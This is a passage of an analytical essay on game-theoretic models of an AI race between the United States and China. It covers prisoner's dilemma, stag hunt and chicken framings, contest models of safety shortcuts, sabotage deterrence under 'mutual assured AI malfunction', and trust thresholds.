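Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that c is larger than supporters of racing admit. They list five catastrophic risks: takeover by misaligned AGI, misuse of AGI that obeys its owners, preventive war, a series of disruptions ending in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. These rest on different assumptions, so a sceptic who rejects one still has to answer the others. If each independently had a 5 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23 percent.

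However, c should include only the part of that risk that racing adds, because the RAND model sets the cost of mutual restraint at zero. A gradual transfer of power to AI, for example, could also happen in a world that developed AGI carefully. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing would make most of these risks worse, because it sacrifices caution and leaves societies less time to adapt. That is plausible, but it leaves the size of the increase unknown.

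They concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race. This puts P above S and makes the game a stag hunt, although their conclusion that racing is in nobody's interest sounds like harmony. They think such certainty is implausible, and add that a state can influence whether its opponent races. That may well be true, but a one-shot model excludes such influence because neither side can respond to the other.

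Belief in a decisive advantage can also be dangerous, even if the advantage isn't real. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) say that AI may never let the United States shift the balance of power dramatically, but that adversaries who believe it will may take extreme preventive action. In that case, g would be small, but the adversaries' belief would make c large. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could demonstrate that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. If rivals believed this, they would have less to fear from coming second.

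### Shared gains in place of catastrophe

Babic and Wong describe a stag hunt that doesn't depend on a catastrophe as large as AGI escaping control. In their version, the stag, or the reward for cooperating, is partly the gains from commercial AI development that benefits both countries and partly the avoidance of dangerous mistakes.

The RAND model can include this, because a benefit that both sides lose when either races has the same effect as a cost. Suppose that mutual restraint brings each state an extra 2 from trade and joint research, which end if either races. With c = 1, R rises from 6 to 8 and T stays at 7.4, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. To choose restraint, each state would still have to be at least 80 percent sure that the other would do the same, because the threshold is now 2.4/3.

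These gains change the game only if they depend on restraint, and one of Babic and Wong's own examples suggests that many do not. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, subject to a 25 percent fee. Babic and Wong defend chip sales on the grounds that they make electronics cheaper for American households and make other countries dependent on American technology. But Trump allowed the sales while insisting that the United States would win the AI race. If trade continues during a race, its benefits add the same amount to all four payoffs and leave the game unchanged.

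Their remarks about open models support their case better. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and run them locally. If AGI spread in the same way, the state that came second would get most of the benefits, so B would be close to A. But developers might keep an AGI with military uses to themselves.

Martin and Kelly's claim that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state also needs qualifying. In the RAND model, it is true if c exceeds g and each state is confident enough that the other will show restraint. With c = 4, that confidence must exceed 60 percent, and below that threshold racing is the rational choice. With c = 1, a state would race even if it were certain of its rival's restraint.

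### Where the inputs come from

The RAND paper's title is more definite than its result. Abraham and colleagues show that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma if both think the gain from racing exceeds the danger, and in a coordination game if both think the danger exceeds the gain. They don't estimate A, B, x or c for either country. An earlier essay, *A Theory of International AI Coordination*, made the same general point, that the variables behind the payoffs determine which game two states play.

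A one-shot model can still help us spot inconsistent positions. One is to claim that the gain from racing while the other side holds back exceeds the cost, and also that a single, unenforced promise of restraint would hold. Another is to justify racing by the prospect of a sudden, overwhelming lead, but estimate the danger as if progress were gradual. But we can't learn from a model how Washington or Beijing ranks the outcomes, and small differences in judgment can mean that they are playing different games.

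To see how small, we can treat c as the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the loss it would cause. If the loss to each state is 40, five times the difference between coming first and second in the worked example, then c is 1 when racing adds a 2.5 percent chance of catastrophe and 4 when it adds 10 percent. The boundary between the two games is at 6 percent, and there is no record of past AGI projects to show whether the risk is 3 percent or 10. The loss is just as hard to estimate, because leaders would have to compare human extinction with a military advantage. If they put it at 400, the boundary falls to 0.6 percent.

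Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments make the same estimates. If one instead puts the risk at 3 percent and the other at 10, both race. Convincing the more worried government that the danger is greater would change nothing, because in this model it still does better to race if its rival is racing. New evidence can stop the race only if it raises the less worried government's estimate of the risk.

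## Contest models: leaders, laggards and what each knows

In the RAND model, the two states are identical and neither knows how much progress the other has made. Contest models drop both simplifications. In these models, a state's chance of reaching AGI first depends on its capability (the talent, computing power and knowledge it starts with) and on how much safety it gives up to go faster. One state can therefore be ahead of the other, and what each knows about the other can change how much risk it takes.

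### Skill, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest between several teams to build the first AI, which later papers have extended. Each team starts with a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

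Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 minus its enmity, so at an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill usually decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners.

If every team knows every capability, only the gap between the top two matters. Suppose the gap is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. In equilibrium the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The second team could draw level by cutting its own safety to 0.3, but winning would then be worth 0.3 to it, the same as letting the leader win (0.6 × 0.5). If the leader chose a higher safety level, the second team would overtake it. With a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2, and the race has an 80 percent chance of ending in disaster.

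The table gives the chance of disaster that follows from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas in four cases.

| Teams, enmity and µ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

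Less enmity between teams makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. Adding competitors has a similar effect in a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), where splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

The effect of knowledge is more surprising. In the top row, a team that knows nothing about its own capability has an even chance of winning without cutting corners, and the extra risk from cutting them would cancel out the gain. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose, because it will probably be beaten unless it cuts corners. But if each team knows only its own capability, a team that cuts corners wins only when both are weak. When capabilities are public, two strong teams will also cut corners if their capabilities are close, and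 two teams are more likely to be close than to both be weak.

The bottom row is an exception. When skill matters little and enmity is moderate, publishing the teams' capabilities makes the race safer than leaving each team to guess its rival's.

### Luck

In Armstrong and colleagues' contest, the slightest advantage wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If k₁ and k₂ are the two states' capabilities minus their safety levels, the first state wins with probability

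exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)),

where exp is the exponential function and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 percent chance of winning when m = 1 and a 73 percent chance when m = 10.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety adds more to the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. Two states that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect outweighs the second unless decisiveness is high. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

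A race is expected to become more decisive as the goal becomes clearer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take to build. They spent heavily and later went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

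Two Cold War cases illustrate how information affects a contest. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders claimed, without proof, to have more long-range missiles than they did. The United States, which believed it was far behind, built missiles quickly instead of conceding, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. Sputnik's launch in 1957, by contrast, publicly proved a small Soviet lead and made President Eisenhower prioritise an American satellite programme he had neglected.

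These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and they are weak tests of it. The United States sped up in both, once after a bluff and once after a demonstration. The space race also posed little shared danger, so we can learn more from it about speed than about risk.

If the model is right, requiring AI developers to disclose their capabilities would be most useful while the route to AGI is unclear, and could backfire near the end of a close race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are less pessimistic about openness. They study two firms that can change speed at any time, and suggest that the results might also apply to the United States and China. Mutual restraint is harder to sustain when a firm's newest capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival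 reacts. In a contest where each side chooses only once, information can help a state decide how much risk to take, but the state has no chance to respond to a breach.

### When a lead is dangerous

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper, that whether a large lead is good for safety depends on what the laggard can do, though Armstrong and colleagues' model might suggest that it always is. In the working paper's model, knowledge grows at random over time, and in each period a state can wait or deploy a technology. Deploying the most powerful version it can build gives the state the best chance of winning, but a version it understands better is less likely to cause a disaster.

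A laggard waits if it has little chance of winning or would not mind losing much. But if enmity is high and its inferior technology has a fair chance of working, it deploys at once, before it knows how to do so safely. If it caught up, it could get the same performance at less risk, so in that case a tie is safer than a gap. The opposite is true in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where states never learn to make a given capability safer.

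Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can backfire by making racing look safe enough to try. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, the laggard holds back when its most powerful technology has a risk of disaster just above 17 percent. Just below 17 percent, both states deploy the most powerful technology they have, and disaster becomes more likely overall. Further safety improvements then reduce the danger, because both states are already deploying. This result qualifies the hope, raised by the RAND model, that research to make safeguards less of a handicap would favour restraint.

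### Four worlds

In Armstrong and colleagues' contest, teams with an enmity of 1 regard defeat as no better than a disaster. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, let a catastrophe be far worse than even a total defeat, and ask when a state would pause its work on superintelligence out of self-interest. They use four variables:

- The capability gap is the leader's head start, with 0 meaning parity.
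- The winner's advantage, W, is the difference between winning and losing safely. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much luck matters. It is the inverse of Emery-Xu and colleagues' decisiveness, so σ = 0.2 means m = 5.
- The catastrophe cost, K, measures how bad losing control of a superintelligence would be. A catastrophe is worth −K to both states. Unlike c in the RAND model, K is the loss if a catastrophe happens, not the expected loss.

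Each state either pauses, with a safety level of 1, or races, with a safety level of 0.85. A racing state that wins therefore has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Racing also adds 0.15 to a state's performance. With σ = 0.2 and no gap, this raises its chance of winning against a pausing rival from 50 to 68 percent.

Let q be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. If its rival pauses, the state should pause too when K is above

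(W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − q) − 1.

If its rival races, it should pause when K is above

(0.85W/0.15) × (exp(0.15/σ) − 1) × (1 − q) − 1.

At parity, with W = 1 and σ = 0.2, these thresholds are K = 0.76 and K = 2.16. Below 0.76, both states race and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, which belongs to the world Roussel and colleagues call preemption. Between the two thresholds, the game is a stag hunt, in the world of trust. Above 2.16, both states pause whatever the other does, and the result is harmony. Within the stag hunt, the trust threshold falls steeply as the danger grows. When K = 1, a state has to be 70 percent sure that its rival will pause before it pauses too, but when K = 2 it has to be only 6 percent sure.

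These values of K look low. With W = 1, a safe loss is worth 0, so K = 1 means a catastrophe is only as far below losing as losing is below winning. Anyone who equates catastrophe with extinction would probably put K well above 2.16.

But the thresholds depend heavily on the other inputs. If uncertainty falls to 0.1, they rise to 1.59 and 8.86, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves the chance of winning. If W falls to 0.7 with uncertainty still at 0.2, they drop to 0.23 and 1.22.

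The 15 percent risk is the model's least well-supported input. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes. Those answers concern advanced AI in general, but the input is supposed to be the risk that racing adds to a careful project. The same figure also determines how much speed a racing state gains. If the risk is 5 percent and the speed gain stays the same, the thresholds at parity become 4.3 and 9.6.

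*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that the size of a shared catastrophe doesn't affect whether to race. In its model, all players suffer the same loss, so the loss cancels out when a player compares deploying with delaying. It doesn't cancel out in Roussel and colleagues' model, because a state that pauses might still win safely.

### Leader and laggard in different games

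A capability gap of 0.2 gives the leader a 73 percent chance of winning when both states make the same choice. The leader's thresholds fall to −0.05 and 0.70, and the laggard's rise to 1.57 and 3.63. The table shows the payoffs at two values of K.

| Outcome for the state | Leader, K = 0.5 | Laggard, K = 0.5 | Leader, K = 1 | Laggard, K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause (R) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
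| It races alone (T) | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| It pauses alone (S) | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Both race (P) | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Its ranking | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Harmony | Prisoner's dilemma |

At K = 0.5, the leader would pause if it could count on the laggard to pause too, but the laggard races whatever the leader does, so both race. At K = 1, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does and the laggard still races, which is the subversion case. Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 27 to 44 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is 6.6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both raced.

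The two states disagree here even though they consider catastrophe equally bad and winning equally valuable. The leader is likely to win anyway, so racing would add little to its chances and put a probable victory at risk, while the laggard has less to lose.

A large enough gap also eliminates the stag hunt. With these inputs, once the gap exceeds about 0.12 (a 64 percent chance of winning for the leader), there is no value of K at which each state would pause if and only if it expected the other to. Promises and hotlines then don't help, because they work by assuring each state that the other will pause. Roussel and colleagues don't convert a lead in months into a gap on this scale, so the American lead could be above or below 0.12.

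In Roussel and colleagues' model, the laggard keeps racing until K reaches about 2.5, however far behind it is, whereas Stafford and colleagues' hopeless laggard gives up. The only downside to racing in the first model is the risk of catastrophe, which a distant laggard almost never causes because it almost never wins. If racing also took a large share of the national budget, it would probably drop out.

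### Paying the laggard

At K = 1, a pause by the laggard would raise the leader's payoff from 0.50 to 0.73 and lower the laggard's from 0.31 to 0.27. The leader would gain about six times what the laggard would lose, so it could pay the laggard to stop and leave both better off. A treaty with identical duties and no payment would fail, because the laggard would give up its best chance in return for restraint the leader would have shown anyway.

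Stafford and Trager (2022) explain in *The IAEA Solution* why cash is a poor way for a leader to pay a laggard to stop racing. A laggard that receives a lump sum can keep the money and go on racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once it is too far ahead for the laggard to threaten it, and a laggard that foresees this won't agree to the deal.

Under one proposal, the leader shares technology in exchange for the laggard doing no research of its own toward transformative AI. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it passes on an older one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either side cheats, the race resumes. Because the laggard never falls further behind, its threat to start racing again stays credible. The model is loosely based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power.

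When ordinary AI advances are valuable and the stakes of winning are high, the bargain may hold only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one example, it works when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the lead is only one discovery, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and if it is three or more, the leader would rather keep its knowledge to itself. Stafford and Trager find that such a bargain can survive imperfect monitoring, but it requires the leader to share technology with the rival it most fears, and to be able to separate what is safe to share from what would help the laggard win.

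### A pause that still has a winner

Roussel and colleagues present their result as a case for a moratorium, but in their model one state still builds superintelligence under a mutual pause. The odds of winning are the same as in an open race, and the winner's system is perfectly safe. This could describe a temporary halt that ends when researchers have solved the control problem, but that assumes they will solve it and that the leader will still be ahead when work resumes.

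Even a small remaining danger can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. If a careful winner has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the payoff from a mutual pause at parity with K = 1 falls from 0.50 to 0.43, below the 0.46 from racing alone.

A moratorium under which nobody builds superintelligence changes more, because the leader now faces the same temptation to break it as the laggard. As with the ban that Katzke and Futerman assume, a state that trusts its rival to comply will itself comply only if it prefers a world without superintelligence to a win that is certain but risky.

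Harmony is no longer possible, however large K is. A state that stops for good while its rival races has no chance of winning and doesn't make the rival's system any safer, so it would do better to race too. The leader in the world of subversion pauses alone only because it expects to win anyway, but under a real moratorium it would stop only if it trusted the laggard to stop too.

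## Chicken and sabotage: models in which rivals threaten each other

In the models discussed so far, a state can restrain itself or race, but it can't threaten its rival. Threats matter in chicken, where each side hopes that fear of a shared disaster will make the other give way. They also matter if a state can attack its rival's AI projects as well as race against them.

### When a second racer adds danger

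The game in the RAND model cannot be chicken because the first state to race imposes the whole catastrophe cost and a second adds nothing. Chicken becomes possible if the cost depends on how many states race. The table keeps the earlier prizes (10 for coming first and 2 for coming second) and a restrained state's one-in-five chance of beating a racer. It varies only the cost that both states bear.

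| Cost with one racer | Cost with two | R | T | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 4.4 | −0.4 | 2 | Stag hunt |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 2 | Chicken |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −2 | Harmony |

The gain from racing alone, g, is 2.4 in every row. A state compares this gain with the loss from the first racer if its rival holds back, or with the additional loss from a second racer if its rival races. In the chicken row these losses are 1 and 3, so a state does better by racing only if its rival holds back. In the harmony row both are 4, so a state always does better by holding back.

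Chicken therefore requires the second racer to add more danger than the first, which can't happen if their accidents are independent. Suppose each racing state has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, whatever the other does. The total risk is 10 percent with one racer and 19 percent with two, so the second adds only 9 percentage points. If a catastrophe means a loss of 40 for each state, each state's expected loss is 4 with one racer and 7.6 with two, and the game is harmony. If each racer's chance is 3 percent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. For the game to be chicken, the two states would have to make each other more dangerous, by cutting tests to keep up or by drifting toward war.

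A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, reaches a similar result for harmony. If only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe, the game in the post's model is harmony only when catastrophe is certain. If a loser's misaligned AI can cause one too, the game is harmony whenever the risk is above a threshold, and the threshold is lower the more dangerous the loser's AI is.

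A believable promise to hold back encourages the other state to cooperate in a stag hunt, but in chicken it encourages that state to race. With the chicken payoffs above, a state should race if it thinks there is more than a 30 percent chance that its rival will restrain itself. There is also an equilibrium in which neither state can predict the other's choice and each races with a probability of 70 percent, so both race 49 percent of the time.

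### Brinkmanship

W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* explains that a player wins at chicken by seeming more willing than the other to risk a crash. But a threat to race no matter what is hard to believe, because against a rival that is certain to race, a state gets 2.6 by giving way and only 2 by racing.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) called one way around this "the threat that leaves something to chance". History News Network illustrates the idea with two people at the edge of a cliff, where neither can push the other off without going over too. As soon as one gives in, both go free and the other wins a large prize. Nobody would believe a threat to jump, but either of them can dance closer to the edge. The one willing to accept a higher risk of an accidental fall wins.

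The same method can protect mutual restraint in the chicken game above. Suppose a state lets its companies and military speed up without further approval if the rival races, so that it might end up racing whether or not its leaders want to. A rival that races gets 7.4 if this response never comes and 2 if it does, compared with 6 for restraint. Any chance of a response above 26 percent therefore deters the rival. At that level, if the rival races anyway, the threat lowers the payoff of the state that made it by an average of only 0.16, compared with 0.6 if the response were certain.

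A state's resolve here is the highest risk of mutual racing it would accept rather than give way. A state gets 7.4 from standing firm if its rival yields and 2 if it doesn't, and it gets 2.6 from giving way, so it should stand firm unless it is at least 89 percent sure that its rival will too. If mutual racing lowers its payoff by 20 instead of 4, the threshold drops to 22 percent. Fear of AI therefore weakens a government's bargaining position. The government that thinks AI less dangerous can accept more risk and will probably get its way. This gives a worried government a reason to hide its worry, so confident public statements about AI would be poor evidence of what leaders believe.

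The political scientist Glenn Snyder compared chicken with the prisoner's dilemma in 1971, and Oye cites his later book with Paul Diesing for its analysis of international crises in terms of payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, a threat to answer racing with racing is credible, since P is above S, but a promise to restrain is not. In chicken, the threat is hard to believe. A government that mistakes a stag hunt for chicken may make a show of resolve and frighten a willing partner into racing.

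Brinkmanship makes sense only if coming second is better than a race between two reckless developers, and analysts disagree about whether it is. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear Fallacy* describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. Each then has a reason to launch an unfinished AGI before its rival can. If defeat is fatal, as the article assumes, coming second (S) is worse than a reckless race (P), and the game is not chicken.

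In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon argues that losing the AI race would be far from fatal for a nuclear power. He thinks AGI would give a state neither a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear adversary nor a perfect defence against its missiles. Nobody could test such a system under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, disconnect its networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. The winner could become much richer and stronger and still be unable to invade a nuclear rival safely. That would raise S and reduce the prize, but only if leaders believe it. In another essay in the collection, Karl Mueller shares Patell and Guest's worry that a mistaken belief in such an advantage could provoke a preventive attack.

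### Sabotage as a third move

Root's first game, the prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, already includes sabotaging the rival's progress as a move.

The common numbers show how that can happen. Suppose both states are developing AGI carefully, and either can delay the other's work enough to raise its own chance of being first from 50 to 80 percent. Sabotage by either side also creates a risk of escalation that lowers each state's payoff by 1. Each state gets 6 if neither attacks and 5 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 7.4 and its victim gets 2.6. These are the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma in the table, with sabotage in place of racing.

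When Root lets the two states play repeatedly, competition and instability get worse, as they do when he adds wonder weapons or pre-emptive strikes. The result for repeated play is surprising, because the chance to retaliate later usually gives states more reason to cooperate. One possible explanation is that a state that loses ground early has less power to retaliate afterwards. In Root's last version, cumulative risks could make cooperation possible. That cooperation supports nonproliferation, or keeping AGI out of other hands, which two states could pursue while still racing each other.

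### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A threat of sabotage might also keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper proposes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. If every state expects this, none should make such a bid.

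Hendrycks and colleagues regard MAIM as the default, because they think that AI projects are fairly easy to disable and that no great power would wait quietly while a rival pulled far ahead. A rival that built a superintelligence would endanger everyone's survival if it lost control of it, and could dominate everyone else if it didn't. Their strategy combines deterrence with efforts to keep AI chips and capabilities from terrorists and with investment in their own country's competitiveness. They reject a moratorium, which they doubt states could verify or enforce, and an American bid for monopoly, which they expect rivals to resist.

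The threat deters racing only if states would sabotage a racer and leave a restrained rival alone. Suppose that racing has a catastrophe cost of 1, and that sabotage always stops the race before anyone bears that cost and leaves the target with a one-in-five chance of being first. Both sides also lose e to the risk of escalation. The saboteur then gets 8.4 − e and its target gets 3.6 − e. A state that expected to be sabotaged would prefer the payoff of 6 from mutual restraint.

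But the threat also has to be credible. A state whose rival is racing can get 5 by joining the race, so its threat to sabotage is credible only if e is below 3.4. If e is below 2.4, however, the state also gains by sabotaging a restrained rival, because 8.4 − e is then more than 6. States then attack each other without provocation, much as they do in Root's first game. Sabotage therefore enforces restraint only when e is between 2.4 and 3.4.

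The width of this range equals the catastrophe cost, so if that cost is 4, the range runs from 2.4 to 6.4. A larger prize moves the range without widening it. For example, if coming second is worth −30 and the catastrophe cost is 1, the range runs from 12 to 13. The two dangers that Hendrycks and colleagues describe therefore have different effects. Fear that a hurried project will escape control is a reason to stop a racer in particular, while fear of domination is also a reason to attack a careful rival that might win.

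For MAIM to work, states must be able to see and reach each other's projects. If sabotage works only 80 percent of the time and a failed attempt leaves the racer ahead, the range shrinks to between 1.9 and 2.2. At success rates below about 71 percent, it disappears. States must also know which actions would provoke an attack and have ways to keep a limited attack from growing into a war. But keeping attacks limited can make unprovoked sabotage more attractive, because it lowers the conflict cost.

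### A threat that states must use early

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised the proposal in the month it appeared, in a RAND commentary titled *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr later restated their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. The threat probably wouldn't deter AI progress either, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could prevent them from striking.

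Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have since answered critics of MAIM, and the original proposal already contains part of a reply to the first objection. It describes a range of actions that starts with covert interference, and a state doesn't have to destroy a whole industry to delay one leading project. But covert action is a weak deterrent if the target mistakes it for an ordinary technical failure. Mueller adds that it is hard to punish an attacker no one can identify. Secrecy therefore makes sabotage less risky for the attacker, and makes it more tempting to attack a rival that has done nothing wrong.

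The lack of a threshold is a harder problem. If AI advances in many small steps, a state can move ahead without doing anything that seems worth a war. Suppose each step lowers its rival's payoff by 0.2 and attacking would lower it by 3. The rival would tolerate each step, even though twenty of them would lower its payoff by 4. It could announce a red line in advance, but would then have to enforce it over a step that looked trivial.

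Mazarr's most important objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction depended on each side being able to retaliate after an attack, so neither had to act on a suspicion. Under MAIM, a state that waits may find that its rival is already too powerful to stop.

With the earlier numbers, a catastrophe cost of 1 and a conflict cost of 3 are within the range where sabotage enforces restraint. A state that suspects its rival of racing gets 5.4 from sabotage whether or not the suspicion is correct. If it can wait for proof and still act in time, it should wait, since it gets 6 if the alarm is false and 5.4 if it is real. But if waiting means losing the chance both to sabotage and to join the race, it gets only 2.6 if the rival is racing. It should then sabotage if it is more than 18 percent sure that the race is real. Rehman and colleagues warned that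 the outcome could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Supporters of MAIM can reply that the danger they describe already exists. If states will attack a rival that is about to dominate them, it is safer to discuss red lines in advance than to ignore the temptation. This is a fair reason to discuss sabotage, but a weaker reason to rely on it. Mazarr reports that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to expect a sudden decisive moment. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, and Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest in which the spread and use of AI matter as much as the best models. That counts against the claim that states already deter each other in this way, although we would see the same thing if no state had yet come near a red line.

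### Defences and promises in place of threats

Mueller sorts the ways to avert attacks on AGI projects into three groups: making attacks likely to fail, threatening retaliation, and offering reassurance or rewards. MAIM concerns attacks meant to stop a race, but a state that mainly worries about war will want to prevent those attacks too.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a strategy that relies mainly on making attacks fail. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. They aim to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course the AI race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it.

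Both measures reduce the temptation to attack. A resilient industry makes sabotage less likely to work. Counters to an adversary's new weapons make coming second less dangerous, which raises B and reduces the advantage of coming first. Resilience in one country helps the other less, though. American defences might persuade Beijing that winning would not let it dominate the United States, but they would not make Beijing feel safer about losing.

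Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" in which Washington and Beijing would formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress, and could work together against shared dangers such as AI-assisted bioterrorism. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign projects, keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare society for AI accidents and attacks. Mazarr accepts that promises alone would achieve little because the two governments don't trust each other much.

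His proposal depends on AI progress being gradual and uneven. If superintelligence arrives in many steps, and in some fields long before others, no single advance leaves rivals at the mercy of the state that made it, so they have less reason to attack in a hurry. A sudden jump would undermine the proposal, because a state that had promised not to attack would have to choose between its promise and what it saw as its survival.

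Mazarr's "restraint" also differs from restraint in the basic game, because a state that promises not to sabotage its rival can still race. If the catastrophe cost is 1, a pact against sabotage leaves both states in the original prisoner's dilemma, where each races and gets 5. The pact lowers the risk of war but doesn't slow a hurried project. MAIM is meant to stop such projects, but at a higher risk of war. Which is better depends partly on whether war or loss of control is the greater danger.

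The two approaches are also hard to combine, because MAIM requires each state to leave its most advanced projects exposed to sabotage and resilience removes that exposure. The superpowers faced a similar choice over missile defence, and in 1972 they agreed to limit it so that each would stay vulnerable to the other's retaliation. A similar limit for AI would leave data centres exposed to terrorists and criminals as well as to the rival state.

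## Models of mistrust: unknown intentions and costly reassurance

Most of the models so far assume that each state knows how the other ranks the outcomes. In practice, two reluctant states may race because neither can tell that the other is reluctant too. A state that hopes to prevent this has to find a way to prove its intentions.

### How defensive moves look hostile

The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this problem in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In a security dilemma, a state that only wants to protect itself builds up its strength, which makes other states less safe. They respond in kind, and the first state takes their response as proof that it was right to worry. Jervis thought the dilemma was worst when attack was easier than defence and offensive weapons looked the same as defensive ones.

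AI seems to do badly on the second count. A model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in other countries' software. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about superintelligence, because they think outsiders could easily distinguish a project to build it from civilian uses of AI. But outsiders who recognised such a project would still not know what its owner meant to do with the result. In 2024, Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman point out that this gives China and Russia good reason to fear for their security.

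Companies can also cause alarm without their government doing anything. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

### The trust threshold

Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) presented a theory of how states can overcome mistrust, which he later developed in his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In his model, a trustworthy state prefers mutual restraint to racing alone (R above T), as in a stag hunt, while an untrustworthy state prefers to race alone (T above R), as in a prisoner's dilemma. Each state knows its own type but not its rival's, and its trust is the probability it assigns to the rival being trustworthy.

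The trust threshold can be written in terms of the four payoffs. For a trustworthy state, restraint gains R − T if the rival restrains and loses P − S if the rival races, so it is the better choice when the probability of the rival's restraint is above

(P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

In the RAND model, where R − T equals c − g, this threshold reduces to g/c. With g = 2.4, it falls from 60 percent when c = 4 to 40 percent when c = 6. A state that fears catastrophe more needs less trust to hold back, because it gains more from mutual restraint and loses no more if it holds back alone.

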